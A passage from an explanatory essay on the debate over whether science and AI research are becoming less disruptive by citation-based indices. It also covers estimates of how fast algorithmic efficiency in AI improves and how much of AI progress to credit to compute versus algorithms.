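The dispute reached *Nature* in August 2026, and neither side conceded. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, announced that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, though the researchers added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline is large and survives the critics' tests. The critics did soften their title. In the preprint they called the data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but in *Nature* they wrote only that the errors "can partially drive" it.

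### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, scores from different decades would be hard to compare. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show that the index tends towards zero as reference lists grow. Articles in *Nature* had 7 references on average in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When every paper cites more, a focal paper's references pick up more citations from papers that don't cite the focal paper itself, so N_R rises. If N_R rose sevenfold in the example above, from 20 to 140, the score would fall from 0.40 to 40/220, or 0.18, even though later papers had used the focal paper in exactly the same way.

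To test this, Petersen and colleagues compared two kinds of article published in the journal *PNAS* between 2011 and 2015, which were similar except that one was longer and had more references. They report that the comparison supports their explanation. They also analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the length of reference lists. Disruption rose slightly from 2005 to 2015, but they consider the trends too small to matter for policy.

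In 2023, Park and colleagues tried to correct for longer reference lists by subtracting a paper's number of references from N_R. Petersen and colleagues argue that this changes almost nothing, because N_R is usually far larger than the number subtracted and grows with the number of papers published multiplied by the length of their reference lists.

In their 2025 reply, Park and colleagues instead left out the R papers and compared real citations with a randomly shuffled network. The real scores fell over time and the shuffled ones stayed flat, which they take as evidence of a real change in science. This evidence is weaker than it looks because shuffling breaks up nearly all the shared references, as Petersen and colleagues had pointed out about an earlier version of the test. Almost every B paper becomes an F paper, and with the R papers gone too, a shuffled network should score close to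 1 every year, whatever happens to the real one. Leaving out the R papers also doesn't correct for longer reference lists, which can turn F papers into B papers because a researcher who cites 50 works is more likely to include an old one than a researcher who cites 7.

### The 2026 review

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on disruption over time and classifies 96 as showing a decline. Only three show a simple rise, and the rest are flat or mixed. The studies that use no citations are the most useful for settling the dispute, because missing references can't affect them. They include analyses of patent text, the features of cars and mobile phones, and recordings of Brazilian music.

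The count overstates the amount of independent evidence. Three of the five reviewers wrote the 2023 paper, and about twenty of the studies use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. The reviewers classify the critique by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline because its regressions still show a negative trend. Some other entries are only indirect evidence. For example, the reviewers count a study that found large teams are less disruptive than small ones, because large teams have become more common. Several of the studies that don't use citations measure how often leading firms lose their position to rivals, which is more relevant to Asterisk's argument about weak competition than to ideas.

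### Disruption in AI research

The review covers several studies of AI with conflicting results. Wu and colleagues report that Tang, Li and Yi analysed 646,100 AI papers published from 1950 to 2019 and found that average disruptiveness fell until 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning came to dominate the field. Another group used a measure based on the content of papers instead of citations, and found that AI papers became less disruptive between 1961 and 2023. Cao and Cai found a noticeable decline in the disruptiveness of AI patents over the past two decades. A 2023 thesis on AI papers up to 2020 found that disruption was still falling in the last years it covered.

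Park and colleagues cite the rise after 2014 in support of their general finding, arguing that if the decline elsewhere were an artefact of the index, young and fast-moving fields would show it too. This is a reasonable argument against a purely mechanical explanation. But the rise depends on recent papers, and Microsoft closed the database used to measure it at the end of 2021, when papers from 2019 had been collecting citations for only two or three years.

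*Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a student project by Lau and Lau at the University of Hong Kong, has more recent data. They calculated DI5nok for 16,202 papers from 2020 to 2024 at four leading conferences (CVPR, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML). The average score fell in 2021 and then rose through 2023 and 2024, which they connect with the field's move to transformers and large language models.

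The sample is a poor guide to research on language models, because 59% of it comes from CVPR, a computer vision conference. It is also far from complete. Lau and Lau report that the four conferences published 5,150 papers in 2020 and more than 11,150 in 2024, so those two years alone had more papers than the whole sample.

A bigger problem is how recent the papers are. Leibel and Bornmann's review cites a recommendation to wait at least three years before calculating a score, and Park and colleagues waited five. Papers from 2024 were at most two years old when the students scored them, while papers from 2020 were five or six. Lau and Lau don't report using the same citation window for every year, and without one the rise in 2023 and 2024 could reflect the age of the papers.

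It is hard to say which way this would bias the trend. Among Nobel-winning papers, those published after 1980 took longer than older ones to reach positive scores, which suggests that early scores can be too low. But scores based on few citations can also be extremely high. Under DI5nok, a single F paper is enough for a score of 1 if no later paper cites five of the references. Lau and Lau found a small set of papers with few citations and very high scores, and suggest that these will influence the field before it recognises them, though the small number of citations is a simpler explanation for the scores.

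### The burden of knowledge

Some researchers use citation data to study why ideas might be getting harder to find. One theory, known as the burden of knowledge, is that as a field accumulates results, each new researcher has to learn more before contributing, so researchers specialise and work in larger teams. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this theory to AI. It examines 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, going back to 1983, and 1,422 prominent preprints, mostly from the past decade or so. The average numbers of authors and references per paper had both grown, and had grown faster for the preprints.

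Both trends have other plausible causes. A commenter on the post argued that universities now expect graduate students to write more papers, which they can do by joining each other's projects, and that conventions about references have changed. The author conceded that the original wording was too strong and said the data added only weak support to evidence from other fields. A team can also grow because larger AI experiments need more engineers to run the training and more people to prepare the data, even if nobody on the team needs to know more than before.

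Longer reference lists aren't separate evidence for the disruption results, because they lower the CD index automatically. Anyone who cites both longer lists and lower scores as signs that AI research is getting harder may be counting the same change in citation habits twice.

### How machine learning papers would score

Disruption scores are particularly hard to interpret in machine learning for several reasons. The most obvious is that companies don't publish many of their best methods. Suppose a company laboratory discovers a better way to train models but keeps it secret, and a university group publishes the same method two years later. The index would credit the university group and date the discovery two years late. If nobody publishes the method, it never enters the data, however much it improved the laboratory's models.

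This could explain another result in Wu and colleagues' review. Jurowetzki and colleagues studied 1.7 million AI papers and found that researchers who moved from universities to industry went on to write less disruptive papers. Companies may have given them more incremental work, or the researchers may not have published their most original work, and citations can't show which.

Machine learning researchers also tend to post a preprint before publishing a conference version, and a database may treat the two as separate works. If half of the citations in the earlier example, which scored 0.40, go to each version, the preprint has 30 F papers and 10 B papers. The 10 B papers that cite the conference version become R papers for the preprint, because they still cite its references, and this raises N_R to 30. The preprint's score is then 20/70, or 0.29.

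Duplicate records of the older work have the opposite effect. If the focal paper cites the preprint of an earlier study and later papers cite the conference version, the database doesn't show that they cite the same study. Losing half of these shared citations would turn 10 of the 20 B papers into F papers and remove 10 of the 20 R papers, raising the score to 60/90, or 0.67. Changes in how well databases merge duplicates could therefore produce a trend in the average score of AI papers.

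Benchmark papers can score high on disruption indices without making any model better. Everyone who reports a result on a popular benchmark cites the paper that introduced it, and few have reason to cite the older datasets it drew on. But if researchers usually report results on a new benchmark and an older one together, the new benchmark's score will be low. Review articles can also score high, since people cite the review instead of the work it summarises. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues excluded reviews for this reason in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (2026).

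The transformer paper could easily get a low score even though the transformer displaced the LSTM. It cites some of the most cited papers in the field, including those on residual networks and the Adam optimiser, a standard routine for adjusting a model's parameters during training. A researcher who trains a transformer with Adam and cites both papers has written a B paper, although the transformer was never meant to replace Adam. Each paper that cites Adam but not the transformer paper is an R paper.

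Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 later papers cite the transformer paper but none of its references, 60 cite it and at least one of its references, and 300 cite only the references. The CD index is (40 − 60)/400, or −0.05, so the paper counts as slightly consolidating. If 5 of the 60 cite at least five of the references, DI5nok is (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78, and the paper counts as highly disruptive.

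One reference can change a paper's score a lot in real data too. Leibel and Bornmann describe a case in which removing a single highly cited work from a paper's reference list raised the paper's score from −0.54 to −0.18.

### What a low score would show

A low disruption score for an AI paper shows that later researchers kept citing the work it built on, but is weak evidence about how much the paper improved AI systems. For example, papers on scaling have good reason to cite both the Chinchilla paper and the earlier rule it corrected, so Chinchilla may well have a low score even though it was valuable to developers.

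Most important discoveries may build on existing theory rather than challenge it. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues compared the disruption scores of 1,214 papers with their authors' own judgements, collected in a survey of researchers in Norway. Papers judged groundbreaking had slightly lower CD scores than the rest, and DI5 had no reliable relationship with the judgements. Researchers may misjudge their own papers, but an earlier study of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year awards found that 77% answered a known question in line with existing theory, while only 11% challenged the existing literature.

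A paper that breaks with earlier work can still have a negative score, because the index subtracts the number of B papers from the number of F papers. Leibel and Bornmann give an example with two papers that each have 10 F papers. The first also has 10 B papers and 100 R papers, and scores 0. The second has 100 B papers and 10 R papers, and scores −0.75. The same number of later papers cited each one without citing its predecessors, but the second was also cited by many more papers that continued the older work.

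A low average for the whole field is even harder to connect with capability progress. If a conference doubles in size and still publishes 100 highly disruptive papers a year, their share halves even though the number of new directions has not fallen. Rapid progress also does not require disruptive papers. Ten improvements that each cut the compute needed for a given performance by a fifth would together cut it by a factor of about nine. Researchers might still cite each one alongside the work it refined.

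Consistently low scores would be more informative about whether the field is changing its foundations. If several databases with properly merged records and a five-year window all showed low DI5 scores for AI papers, that would be some evidence that researchers were still extending the same basic methods. This would matter to someone who thinks further progress requires replacing the transformer. Low scores wouldn't show how fast models were improving, because a disruption score can't be converted into FLOP saved. A field could have the same low average whether its algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year or had stopped improving.

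## Algorithmic efficiency: the compute needed for a fixed performance

Measures of algorithmic efficiency, unlike disruption scores, are expressed in units of compute. They are based on the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Most estimates assume this factor is the same at every level of performance, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from some important methods grow with compute.

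Researchers measure a whole field's progress by comparing methods from different years. They report either a yearly factor, which is how many times less compute is needed after a year, or a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. A halving time of T months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), so a halving time of 8 months means a yearly factor of about 2.8.

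There are two main ways to estimate this rate from released models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls one "lines on a graph". The analyst picks a score, finds the least compute that any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measures how fast that minimum falls. If the minimum was 10²⁴ FLOP one January and 10²³ FLOP the next, efficiency rose tenfold in a year. This method requires few assumptions, but only a handful of models ever set a new minimum, so one unusual model can change the result.

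The alternative is to fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement left after accounting for compute, so any error in the compute figures ends up in the estimate.

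### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

The first well-known estimate for neural networks came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI. The paper's target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time.

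Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the later designs using open-source code and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet's performance. They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes and used half as many operations in each. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient over the same period.

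The result depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much each training step changes the parameters. This often raised a model's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on its final accuracy.

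They found a similar rate for a harder ImageNet target and a much faster one in translation, where the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years. They believed the 44-fold figure was probably an underestimate. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the invention of AlexNet, and earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it. The measurement also leaves out gains from better training data, because every model learned from the same photographs.

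### Ho and colleagues' equation for language models

Retraining a decade of language models would be far more expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted an equation to published results from 2012 to 2023. They collected more than 400 models with a measured loss on one of three standard collections of text, and 231 of these had all the information they needed. Their equation adds the publication date to the scaling law for pretraining loss:

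L = F + a·N^(−p)·e^(−g(Y−Y₀)) + b·D^(−q)·e^(−h(Y−Y₀))

As in the original law, F is the error that remains at any scale, a·N^(−p) is the error from having only N parameters, and b·D^(−q) is the error from having only D tokens of training data. The added factor e^(−g(Y−Y₀)), where Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year, shrinks the parameter error by a constant percentage each year for a model of unchanged size. The factor with h does the same for the data error.

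A year of better methods multiplies the parameter error by e^(−g). A developer could get the same reduction with the old methods by using e^(g/p) times as many parameters. Similarly, a year of progress is worth e^(h/q) times as much data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so

yearly gain in efficiency = e^(g/p + h/q)

Suppose better methods double the value of each parameter every 24 months and the value of each token every 12 months. Over 24 months, parameters become worth twice as much and tokens four times as much. Multiplied together, these give an eightfold gain, or a doubling every 8 months.

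Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, a and b differ between the three text datasets, while the exponents and rates of progress are the same for all three. They set F to zero because they could not estimate it from their data.

Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months. In the March 2024 version of their paper, the preferred equation gave 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the later conference version, the preferred equation gave 6.1 months and the average across different equations was 7.5 months. The interval for that average runs from about 2 to 22 months, which means the compute needed fell between about 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. They are sceptical of the fastest rates in this range.

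The interval is wide partly because newer models tended to be both larger and better designed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the data show no gain as large as even 10,000-fold. Despite these rapid gains, Ho and colleagues attribute more of the improvement in performance to growing compute than to better methods.

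They also estimated that the transformer alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The transformer lowered the loss by only 4.6%, but this equals a large gain in compute because the loss falls very slowly as compute grows. By these figures, ten times the compute would lower it by only about 5%. A small error in the estimate of how fast the loss falls with compute would therefore change the estimated gain a lot.

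### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a capability index instead of loss:

capability = k·ln(training compute) + algorithmic quality

The method estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k known, the equation gives the algorithmic quality of every other model, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year.

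The range around that figure is 1- to 50-fold, mostly because k comes from only 12 models. The estimate is fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. Following the models with the highest algorithmic quality at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

Mertens and colleagues got a lower figure from their 809 models. They found that methods shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 7.5-fold between a period centred on spring 2023 and one centred on autumn 2024. That is about 3.4-fold a year.

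In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score threefold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model, not training it. They multiplied the tokens that models used on a benchmark by the price per token, and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Competition and cheaper chips caused some of the fall. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much above cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

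*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) reports the fastest published rates. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. He then drew lines on a graph to measure how fast the least compute needed to reach each of a series of minimum scores had fallen. The median was a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted toward the minimum scores he trusted most was 57-fold.

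The estimated efficiency gains for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest estimate involved Grok 3, an xAI model that used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. That difference is too large to reflect one week of efficiency gains across the field.

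A commenter argued that Grok 3 and another unusually large model caused the high average. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. For one score that a DeepSeek model had reached in September 2025, Scher predicted that the compute needed would fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold.

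In his review of these estimates for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold, though he says the figure might change from day to day. Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. He relies most on Gundlach and colleagues' data because he is mainly interested in the cost of running AI systems as researchers.

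| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition accuracy | Training compute | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Training compute | 2.8 (1.5–64) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Training compute, through shared methods | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scores on single benchmarks | Cost of running the model, after adjustments | 3 |
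| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability index | Training compute | 6 (1–50) |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | Least training compute of any model | 16–57 |
| Epoch AI | Capability in general | Training compute, including post-training | 10 (2–50) |
| Tadepalli | Performance on a fixed task | Mainly compute for running the model | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It matters to a government that wants to know how soon a small group could train a model that only the largest companies can train today. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best models, which forecasters of takeoff need to know. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating what the old methods would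 have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them.

Scher expects catch-up to be faster in some respects, because followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model. But he notes that if extra compute does little for the best models, better methods could be especially valuable at the frontier.

Even in the same dataset, the drop in the least compute needed for a given score can differ greatly from the estimate of shared progress. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute needed for a modest benchmark score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. They estimated shared progress at 7.5-fold over roughly the same period.

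Some of that gap comes from looking only at the most efficient model. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after adjusting for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. If this variation were random and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most efficient of 50 models would typically need about a fifth as much compute as the most efficient of 5. The lowest compute requirement would therefore fall as developers released more models, even if methods had not improved.

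Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes catch-up look faster. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled. Scher includes them, because developers who are catching up will normally have a better model to learn from. His reasoning makes sense for catch-up, but it doesn't apply to the most capable model in the world, which has no better model to learn from.

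The estimate also depends on whether performance is measured by loss or by benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used loss on ordinary text, which doesn't capture the effect of later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. Benchmark scores do capture it, but they also rise when training data is chosen to resemble the test. Progress should therefore be faster on benchmarks, though some of it may not carry over to other tasks.

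Developers often don't disclose a model's training compute, so analysts must estimate it or leave the model out. Scher had no good estimate for OpenAI's o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including it could have made the line for that score much less steep. A model whose compute is badly underestimated is likely to set a false minimum, so errors in the estimates don't cancel out. An early version of Scher's analysis found an efficiency gain of about 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

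The amount of compute used after pretraining is even less well known. Scher left it out because he thought it was under 10% of the total for the vast majority of his models, though he acknowledges that Grok 4 used a lot. He also scored reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so his estimate counts gains from the extra compute they use to answer as gains in training efficiency. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold is meant to include all training compute, despite the lack of public data on post-training.

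For these reasons, agreement between estimates can be misleading. Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all give figures of about three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence. It attributes Gundlach and colleagues' result mainly to distillation, which can't explain a fall in language models' loss since 2012.

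### Whitfill's objection

The most serious criticism of the regressions is that they may attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress wrong no matter how many models the analyst collects.

In their equation, Ho and colleagues assume that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. This is clearly false, but it would matter little if differences in methods were unrelated to how much compute and data each developer used. Whitfill argues that they probably are related, because developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a run to pay for.

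Suppose that, within a given year, developers with ten times the data also have methods that get twice as much out of each token. Their effective data is then 20 times as large, but the regression includes only the tenfold difference. It will attribute the whole advantage to the extra data and overestimate q, the exponent on data, by 30%. The rate of progress from data is h/q, so the regression will underestimate it. If the true gain were threefold a year, the estimate would be at most 2.3-fold.

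The bias could also go the other way. A company with much better methods might do only a modest training run because that already gives it the best product, while a rival with worse methods spends heavily to keep up. Extra data would then seem to help little, so the regression would underestimate q and overestimate progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when better methods were paired with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they were paired with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

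He compared values of q to get a sense of which way the real bias goes. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give a q of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. If their q is nine times too low, their estimate of the continuous growth rate could be nine times too high, and a gain of 2.8-fold a year would become one of about 12%.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there are good reasons to think it is too pessimistic. Under his formula, the bias could reduce q from 0.37 to 0.04 only if developers with ten times the data had methods nearly eight times worse, which would cancel almost all of their advantage. Much of the gap more likely arises because Ho and colleagues set F to zero. Real losses level off as they approach F, and an equation without F can fit this only with a smaller q. Omitting F would also make h smaller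 in roughly the same proportion, leaving h/q about the same. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues report that including F made little difference to the halving time.

The general objection still stands, and nobody knows the direction of the bias. Anson Ho, who led the original study, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches all point to it. But the approaches aren't very independent. Ho also led the work on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, several of the estimates use Epoch AI's data, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to train.

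Two of the newer estimates partly avoid the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures the effect of compute within families that share a recipe, so differences between developers can't distort it. But it then applies a figure from 12 Meta models to every other developer. Mertens and colleagues adjust for each developer's average efficiency, which removes any lasting advantage one company has over another. They can't adjust for differences between one company's own models, so the bias would return if companies saved their best methods for their largest runs.

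Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign methods and amounts of compute at random. Without them, comparisons between individual models are a useful check, since they don't depend on a regression across developers. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a much better OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same training compute, and infers a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, an open-source project that matches its performance. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years, which includes better data and better use of the chips, is a gain of about 1.9-fold a year.

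## The shares credited to compute and to algorithms

Whether a threefold or tenfold yearly gain in efficiency accounts for much of AI progress depends on how fast training compute grew at the same time. One simple comparison is growth accounting, which economists use to divide economic growth between labour, capital and everything else. The logarithms of the growth factors for training compute and efficiency add up to the logarithm of the growth in effective compute. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, then

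algorithms' share of growth = ln a / (ln a + ln c)

An older estimate put the growth of training compute at 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The table shows the share credited to algorithms under each estimate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute growing 4.1-fold | Compute growing 5-fold |
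|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 44% | 41% |
| 10-fold | 62% | 59% |
| 50-fold | 73% | 71% |

Updating the compute figure lowers the share by two or three points, while the uncertainty about efficiency moves it by about 40 points.

The bottom row is also less meaningful than the others because it mixes two different groups of models. The fastest published rates, such as Scher's 16- to 57-fold, measure how much less compute developers need to match an old score, but the row combines them with the growth of the largest training runs.

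Researchers disagree about the split even when they use similar data. Epoch AI writes that scale dominates the story of AI progress, but Anson Ho's best guess, also published by Epoch AI, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would give algorithms the larger share. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. If those are shares of effective compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 11-fold a year for 60% and 625-fold for 80%. The higher share is believable only if training compute has grown much more slowly, by less than 1.8-fold a year if efficiency improves tenfold. Growth that slow is conceivable at Anthropic, where Kaplan reports that most of the models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

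The compute share also includes some ideas from outside machine learning. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. Compute grows fivefold, so developers must be getting about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, largely because of better chips. With a tenfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, the split would be 59% algorithms, 32% extra spending and 9% cheaper computation.

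### When compute and methods depend on each other

Growth accounting gives a single answer because it assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Otherwise, the shares depend on the order in which the analyst makes the changes, as in Davidson's example of the 2025 and 2026 algorithms. The problem can be much worse than it was there. Suppose an old and a new method get these benchmark scores:

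| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 30 |
| New method | 12 | 50 |

A developer who goes from the old method with small compute to the new method with large compute gains 40 points. If the developer increases compute first, compute is credited with 20 points and the method with the other 20. If the developer changes the method first, the method is credited with only 2 points and compute with 38. The order matters because 18 of the 40 points appear only when the developer has both the new method and large compute.

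The Shapley average of the two orders gives compute 29 points and the method 11. This is the same as dividing the 18 joint points equally. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to assess language models working in teams, lists four conditions that no other rule satisfies:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable contributors get equal shares.
- A contributor that never changes the result gets nothing.
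- When two problems are combined, the shares in each add up.

These conditions make the Shapley value a reasonable way to share credit, but not a prediction, because no experiment on these two methods would give a difference of 29 points. The score would fall by 38 points if the developer lost only the extra compute, and by 20 if it lost only the new method. These losses add up to 58 points, more than the total gain of 40.

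Compute's share also depends on the scale used for the scores. Measured in points, the share ranges from 50% to 95% and averages 73%. If the scores are percentages and the analyst converts them to log-odds, the range narrows to 61–91% and the average rises to 76%.

### Ho and colleagues' split

Ho and colleagues applied both growth accounting and Shapley values to language models. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Multiplied by their 22,000-fold efficiency gain, this gives about 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. They attribute slightly under two-thirds of this growth to compute, though their figures give 58% on a logarithmic scale.

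To calculate the Shapley values, Ho and colleagues used their fitted equation to predict how much of the drop in perplexity between pairs of well-known models came from larger models, from more data and from later publication dates. They concluded that larger models and more data produced 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms 5–40%. The table shows algorithms' share for each pair in the conference version of their paper. In the table, RNN stands for recurrent neural network, the older family of designs that includes the LSTM, and Gopher is a large DeepMind model.

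| Starting model | To LSTM | To transformer | To GPT-2 | To GPT-3 | To Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | 44% | 32% | 33% | 24% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) | – | 18% | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Transformer (2018) | – | – | 5% | 7% | 13% |

Algorithms get a smaller share when the comparison starts later. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an earlier study of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, found a similar shift. Algorithms produced 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% between ResNeXt-101 and the still later BiT-L. Across all the pairs of models they compared, algorithms mostly contributed 25% to 70%, and compute 30% to 55%.

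Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share of progress in language models fell because developers increased model size and data faster, especially once they began building much larger models around 2018. Their equation has a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so algorithms can lose share only in this way, and the drop doesn't show that researchers were running out of ideas. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate changed after various dates and found no clear slowdown after 2018, though they had too little data to detect a small one.

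The figures for individual pairs are even less reliable. Between the LSTM and the transformer, the equation attributes 83% of the improvement to more parameters and only 18% to algorithms (the percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding). But the equation includes only a model's size, data and publication date, so it doesn't capture the transformer's new architecture. Ho and colleagues describe the Shapley figures as illustrative and say that they only weakly support the conclusion that compute mattered more.

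### Mertens and colleagues' 809 models

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. For each model, they recorded the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, and then fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β·log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

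The period effect represents shared methods and is the same for all models released in the same period, of which there are three. The developer effect represents a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", which can include private data and engineering skill as well as algorithms. The model effect is everything the other terms leave unexplained.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, developers for 14% and model effects for 47%. Shared methods account for most of the rest. Compute's share rises to 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers.

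They then used the equation to compare the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After a correction for guessing, Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute, scored 84.6%. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15% in those periods, Google's Flan-UL2 in the first and Nvidia's Minitron 4B in the last. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the change in log-odds.

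| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 performed worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Among small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and shared and private methods contributed about equally.

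Developers also differ widely in compute efficiency. Under the equation, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. Some of this advantage comes from compute rather than technique, because it includes the effect of distillation from larger models, whose compute isn't counted.

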